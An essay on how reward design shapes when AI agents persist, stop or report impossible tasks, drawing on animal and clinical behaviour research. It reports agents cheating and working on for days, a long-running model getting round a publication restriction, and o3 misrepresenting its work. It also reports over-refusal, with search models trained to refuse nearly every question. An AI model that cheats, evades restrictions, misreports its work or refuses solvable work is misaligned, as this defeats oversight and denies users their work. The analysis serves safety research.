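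A pass-or-fail reward could produce both kinds of behaviour. An agent earns nothing if it stops before passing, and it expects to earn nothing more by continuing once it believes it has passed. An agent trained this way might work for hours on an impossible task yet stop after 12 minutes on a task it wrongly believes it has finished. AutoLab's tasks start with a working program, so an agent that treats a working program as a pass would stop early. The partial reinforcement account does not explain these early stops, because the agents stopped when they thought they had succeeded, not after a run of failures.

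This explanation doesn't fit the agents that stopped even though they knew they hadn't finished, but a length penalty might explain their behavior. Some developers subtract a small amount from the reward for each token, step or unit of time, to discourage agents from wasting resources. As in the earlier calculation of when to stop, a large enough penalty should teach an agent to give up sooner on the kinds of task it rarely passes.

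This is the opposite of the partial reinforcement extinction effect, and it matches the reports that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 stop early most often on large, difficult tasks. But the same behaviour could come from a limit on context, the amount of text a model can read at once. If training episodes failed whenever they reached that limit, an agent would learn to finish before reaching it. Some users have seen Opus 4.5 stop just before running out of context. They saw less of this with a version of Opus 4.6 that can read a million tokens, although it still sometimes stopped long before its limit.

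Deliberate training for long work is a likely cause of the persistence that OpenAI saw in its new model. Rewarding agents for finishing tasks that take many hours also rewards them for continuing through many obstacles. However, longer tasks usually have lower pass rates, so agents trained on them also tend to be rewarded less often. OpenAI has not published a comparison that separates the effects of long tasks and rare rewards.

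## Changing the rewards so that an agent stops when it should

An agent trained with a plain pass-or-fail reward gets no reward for stopping to report that a task is impossible. A developer can change this by rewarding correct reports, penalizing each step, including tasks known to be impossible in training, or giving the agent a reliable signal that it cannot succeed. Most of these changes can also teach an agent to give up on tasks it could have solved.

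### Paying for a correct report

Suppose an agent has failed k times and has to choose between reporting that the task is impossible and working on until its budget runs out. Let m be the probability, after those failures, that the task is impossible. Let q now be the chance that going on leads to a pass if the task is possible. If a pass earns 1 and a correct report earns s, reporting earns s·m on average and going on earns (1 − m)·q. Stopping is better when

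s·m > (1 − m)·q

If reports earn no reward, s is 0 and stopping is never better than continuing. The table shows how large the reward must be to make stopping better in six hypothetical situations.

| Situation | m | q | Stopping is better if s is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind of task, at the start | 10% | 60% | 5.4 |
| Familiar kind, after several failures | 50% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Familiar kind, after many failures | 90% | 60% | 0.07 |
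| Hard kind of task, at the start | 10% | 5% | 0.45 |
| Hard kind, after several failures | 20% | 5% | 0.2 |
| Very hard kind, at the start | 10% | 1% | 0.09 |

A reward of 0.5 for correctly reporting that a task is impossible works well for the familiar tasks, because the agent keeps trying until the task is slightly more likely to be impossible than not. But on the hard tasks, the agent scores more by reporting immediately, even though nine in ten of them are solvable. Out of 1,000 hard tasks, an agent that tries them all passes 45 and scores 45 points, while one that reports them all as impossible is right about the 100 that are impossible and scores 50.

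Training may not correct this habit. If the agent reports in every rollout that a solvable task is impossible, a group baseline gives every rollout an advantage of zero, and the agent never learns that it could have passed.

With a small penalty of 0.05 for each false report, an agent that reports all 1,000 hard tasks earns only 5 points, so trying them is better again. A penalty of 1 would be too large. An agent that thought a hard task was equally likely to be possible or impossible would lose 0.25 points on average by reporting it, so it would keep working.

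Developers can also reward a report that a task is impossible only when it gives the right reason. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) separates whether a task is feasible, which depends on the task and its environment, from whether a particular agent succeeds at it. On an infeasible task, the agent has to abstain and identify the blocker, such as a missing prerequisite. An agent that called every hard task impossible would rarely name a real blocker, so it would get little reward. But in these tasks, the evidence of infeasibility is in the instructions or the starting environment. The method would be harder to apply to a task that looks impossible only after many failed attempts.

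### What happened when search agents could refuse

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, tested a cruder version of this reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed value for declining to answer, even when the question had an answer. Some models started reinforcement learning directly, while others first imitated 5,000 examples from a stronger model.

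| Pay for refusing | Correct, without imitation | Refused, without imitation | Correct, after imitation | Refused, after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 55.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | not reported | not reported |
| 0.2 | 0% | 92.1% | 48.8% | 23.9% |
| 0.8 | not reported | not reported | 42.6% | 44.1% |

The collapse at a refusal reward of 0.05 is surprising, because a model that can learn to answer half the questions should refuse only those it has less than a one-in-20 chance of getting right. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which probably contributed. If seven of eight rollouts give wrong answers and one refuses, the refusal gets an advantage of +2.65, exactly what a correct answer would get in its place. So on questions the model hasn't yet learned to answer, even a tiny reward for refusing pushes it towards refusing as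 strongly as a pass would push it towards answering.

Zhang and colleagues got better results by adjusting the reward for each question. They first measured how often a model that never refused got the question right, then set a higher reward for refusing the questions it usually got wrong. In their best version, the reward for refusing was about 0.13 on a question the model answered correctly half the time and 0.45 on one it answered correctly one time in 20. They also lowered the reward whenever the model refused more often than expected. After imitation, this model answered 52.9 per cent of questions correctly and refused 19.2 per cent. When it answered, it was right 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 55.9 per cent without any reward for refusing.

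This design gives the largest reward for giving up on the questions the model is worst at, whether or not they have answers. That may suit a search assistant, whose users could prefer no answer to a wrong one, but it would discourage a coding agent from attempting the problems it most needs to learn to solve. The experiment also measured whether the model answered, but not how many searches it made first.

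### Charging for steps or tokens

Rewarding correct reports does not by itself make an agent stop early. If extra steps carry no penalty, the agent can use its whole budget and file the report at the end. It still collects s if the task is impossible, and it may pass if the task is possible. The inequality above applies only when continuing means losing the chance to report.

A penalty for each attempt gives the agent a reason to report failure sooner. By the stopping rule worked out earlier, another attempt is worth making only while its chance of passing exceeds the penalty. The reward for correctly reporting failure doesn't affect this comparison, because the agent can collect it before or after the extra attempt. That reward only determines whether the agent admits failure at all. As before, too high a penalty discourages the agent from starting tasks it rarely passes.

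The effect of a step penalty also depends on which runs it applies to. *Bench2Robust* (2026) trains agents to recover from tool failures. An agent that completes its task loses 0.02 of its reward for every step after the twelfth, down to a minimum reward of 0.3. An agent that doesn't complete it gets up to 0.3 for the required actions it carried out, with no deduction for length. This encourages speed on solvable tasks but doesn't reward an agent for stopping sooner on an impossible one. It also means that late success earns little more than partial completion. Finishing at step 47 earns 0.3, while stopping with nine-tenths of the required actions done earns 0.27.

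The same reward separately penalises repetition, reducing the score to 0 if the agent makes four or more identical calls. This discourages the behaviour most like a rat's lever pressing and leaves the agent free to try something different. It could also punish sensible repetition, such as checking several times whether a slow job has finished.

### Including impossible tasks in training

To reward an agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, a developer has to know which training tasks are impossible. The easiest way is to break some on purpose, by removing a file or disabling a tool. Adding such tasks without rewarding correct reports achieves little, because every rollout on them scores 0. *Bench2Robust* includes impossible episodes but doesn't reward the agent for correctly abstaining. It relies on explicit instructions to stop once the agent has tried every path, and doesn't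 claim that the reward taught the agent to abstain.

The right share of impossible tasks depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues also tried mixing unanswerable questions into training with an ordinary pass-or-fail reward. Without imitation beforehand, the model refused 6.0 per cent of test questions when a tenth of its training questions were unanswerable, and 52.2 per cent when three-tenths were. After imitation, it refused only 1.8 per cent even with three-tenths, probably because it almost never refused at the start of this training and so there were few refusals to reward. Shi and colleagues' smallest model likewise needed more unanswerable problems than the others before it learned to decline.

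The training mix also affects the agent's estimate of how common impossible tasks are. Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance of solving a task if it is possible. If 30 per cent of its training tasks were impossible, any reward above 0.12 for reporting this makes it better to report at the start. If only 2 per cent were impossible, the reward would have to exceed 2.45. An agent trained on the 30 per cent mix and then used where impossible tasks are rare would give up far too often.

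### A reliable signal that success is unavailable

A clear signal avoids much of this trade-off. If a tool returns a message that a required file has been deleted and the agent cannot restore it, m rises to nearly 1, and even a very small reward for stopping makes it worthwhile. Hard tasks without such a message are unaffected.

The signal has to be accurate, though, especially when impossible tasks are rare. If 1 per cent of tasks are impossible, and the signal flags all of them and 1 per cent of the solvable ones, only about half of the flagged tasks are impossible.

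The signal can also come from inside the model. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to read a language model's internal activity as it worked on a mathematics problem and estimate the model's chance of reaching the right answer. When the estimate fell below a chosen value, which represents the reward for abstaining, the program stopped the model. The language model's weights did not change.

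Without this rule, one model solved 16 per cent of a set of olympiad problems. When the rule stopped it on 90 per cent of the problems, it solved 64 per cent of the rest, compared with 34 per cent for the alternative methods. But 64 per cent of the remaining tenth is only 6.4 per cent of all the problems, so the model lost more than half of its correct answers at this setting. Stopping it less often would have kept more of them.

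Davidov and colleagues prove that, with perfect estimates, the rule never does worse on average than letting the model finish. They also show that it can stop too soon if a poor position later improves, because waiting itself has value. This risk matters more for agents, since a test result or a newly found file can make a task that looked hopeless solvable.

Agents can also continue because they don't know that they have succeeded. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents involved had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They had read in the public description of the test that a correct answer was not enough, so they kept working, in many cases for days. OpenAI's version of the checker did not have this extra requirement, so further work could not have improved their scores, but the agents had not been told this.

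### What OpenAI has done

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the clearest published case of a developer rewarding a frontier model for honestly admitting that it could not complete a task. The tasks were partly or entirely infeasible. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access or a job far too large to finish. In others, OpenAI disabled a tool, made it return error codes, or removed something the user had referred to, such as an image.

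It then compared the reasoning version of GPT-5 with its predecessor, o3. The first three rows show how often each model's response misrepresented what it had done or thought. The last row shows how often each model declined questions that it should have declined, on the AbstentionBench test described earlier.

| Test | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 17% | 47% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 11% | 61% |
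| Questions about a missing image | 9% | 87% |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 53% | 44% |

GPT-5 did better than o3 on all four tests, and on 10 of the 11 kinds of coding obstacle. It improved most on tests that closely resembled its training and least on the more general set of unanswerable questions. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from this training.

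OpenAI's results don't show that GPT-5 stops sooner either, because an agent that worked for ten hours before admitting failure would do as well on these tests as one that stopped after a minute. On Zhong and colleagues' contradictory coding tasks, GPT-5 still cheated often until it had an explicit way to ask for help. OpenAI did not report how the training affected GPT-5 on hard but solvable tasks.

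OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the system card for a later model, adds a test for whether the model asks for confirmation unnecessarily, a problem OpenAI had seen in GPT-5.1. Rewarding a model for stopping to ask could cause this problem, but so could many other parts of its training.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced more training of this kind. On August 18, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company was training its most capable models to be more honest about their actions, capabilities and limitations, across more stages of reinforcement learning. Eight days later, OpenAI's post about the incident listed difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the causes. OpenAI said it was expanding its use of graders that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It has not published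 the size of these rewards or any results.

Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune article, reports a related criticism from Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors. They examined the scoring of the July test and concluded that an agent unable to solve a task got the same failing score whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Knox considers this a probable reason for the agents' behaviour. However, test scores don't normally update the weights, so they could have influenced the agents only through what the agents expected from earlier training or had read about the test.

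Developers can train agents to be honest without rewarding them for stopping. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a method in which the model gives its main answer, then writes a separate report on its own work. OpenAI rewards the report only for honesty, and this reward does not affect the one for the main answer. Since admitting failure never replaces a pass, an agent trained this way has no reason to give up on hard tasks and no new incentive to stop early.

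Honesty may also spread from one kind of task to another. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of training on honesty, openness to correction and similar traits to an otherwise ordinary mix in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. On 44 of 53 other tests, including tests of deception and cheating, the resulting model did better than one trained with the same computing power but without the addition. This comparison is better controlled than the one between GPT-5 and o3. But the added training used conversations, and the results do not show when an agent would abandon a long task.

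### Rewarding a different response in the clinic

Clinicians face a similar problem with children who hit themselves or others to get attention or a toy. In functional communication training, a therapist teaches the child to ask by touching or handing over a picture card. The child then gets the reward for using the card and no longer for hitting, so hitting usually declines quickly. For an agent, reporting that a task is impossible corresponds to using the card, and retrying corresponds to hitting.

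When the card stops working, for example because a parent is on the phone, the old behaviour may return. This is the resurgence described earlier in animals. *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* cites a study by Volkert and colleagues in which the old behaviour returned in four of five participants after the card stopped bringing rewards or brought them only once in 12 requests. It also cites a study by Mace and colleagues in which problem behaviour returned more strongly and lasted longer after this training than after extinction alone.

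Momentum theory predicts this because it ties a response's persistence to all the reward in a situation, whichever response earns it. Rewards for using the card suppress hitting while they last, but they also add to the total reward and so make hitting more persistent. When the rewards end, the suppression disappears but the added persistence remains. On this theory, therapists should reward the card less often and continue treatment for longer.

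The study tested this advice on four children with autism, aged three to 16. It combined both recommendations with less frequent reward for the problem behaviour before treatment. Problem behaviour returned less with this combination than with the standard treatment. But with so few children and all three changes made together, it is unclear which change helped.

Other evidence is less favourable to the theory. Some of the treatment studies that Kranak and colleagues reviewed found little or no difference between the reward rates or treatment lengths they compared. Resurgence as Choice, the rival theory, also explains the behaviour's return without assuming any hidden strengthening.

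*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (Cesarano, 2026), a theoretical paper on teaching autistic learners, describes a model in which other reward in a situation has nearly the opposite effect. The model's learner changes according to the difference between the reward it gets and the reward it expected in that situation. If it has come to expect 0.5 in a room whatever it does, a reward of 1 for a response strengthens that response only half as much as it would if the learner expected nothing. This fits the slower pecking of Nevin's pigeons when they also received free food, but not their greater persistence.

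In agents, rewarding reports could strengthen retrying in a simpler way. Suppose four of eight rollouts of an impossible task retry 30 times and then report correctly, while the other four never report. Under GRPO, the four that reported get an advantage of +1, which applies to each of their 30 retries as well as to the report. If the other four also retried about 30 times, the effects on retrying roughly cancel. If they gave up after a few attempts without reporting, training on the group strengthens retrying.

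### Testing for resurgence in agents

Researchers could test for resurgence by training copies of one agent on pass-or-fail rewards, then adding a reward for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. Some copies would get a lot of this reporting reward and others little, until all of them stopped equally often. Other copies would learn to stop by imitating recorded examples, without the reporting reward. The researchers would then remove the reporting reward and continue training all the copies on the same mix of solvable and impossible tasks.

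Momentum theory predicts that retrying will return most strongly in the generously rewarded copies. The calculation showing why stopping never earns more reward than going on predicts a slow return in every copy, because solvable tasks still reward going on and nothing rewards stopping any more. By that calculation, the earlier rewards should make no difference once the copies stop equally often.

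In ordinary use, an agent's weights are fixed, so the end of rewards can't by itself make it start retrying again. But users can ignore its reports. In a second test, researchers could reply only "continue" each time an agent correctly reports that a task is impossible, and count how many reports it makes before it starts retrying or looks for a way around the restriction. This is closer to the example of the child whose parent is on the phone. The result would need careful interpretation because "continue" is also an instruction, and an obedient agent might resume work for that reason alone.

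### The cost of stopping sooner

Developers want to keep some persistence. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI called models that can work persistently for long periods crucial for solving complex tasks. The long-running model found a significantly better way to train a small language model before it got around a restriction to publish its results. OpenAI lists six later record-setting entries in the same contest that cite the model's work.

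A single reward for correctly stopping can suit some tasks badly, such as an open research problem. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the problem has no solution the agent could find, and a 1 per cent chance that the agent succeeds if it has one. If a pass is worth 1, stopping is better whenever the reward for correctly stopping is above about 0.001. If a solution is worth 1,000 times as much as an ordinary pass, that reward would have to exceed 1.1. A developer who wants an agent to attempt such problems, and also to report a missing file promptly, has to either give a pass on the research problem a much higher value or train the agent to follow instructions about how long to try.

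Before OpenAI restored access to the long-running model, it added a monitor that checks the whole session and can pause the session so that the user can decide whether to continue. The monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a restriction, so an agent that spent all night on harmless attempts at an impossible task might not set it off.
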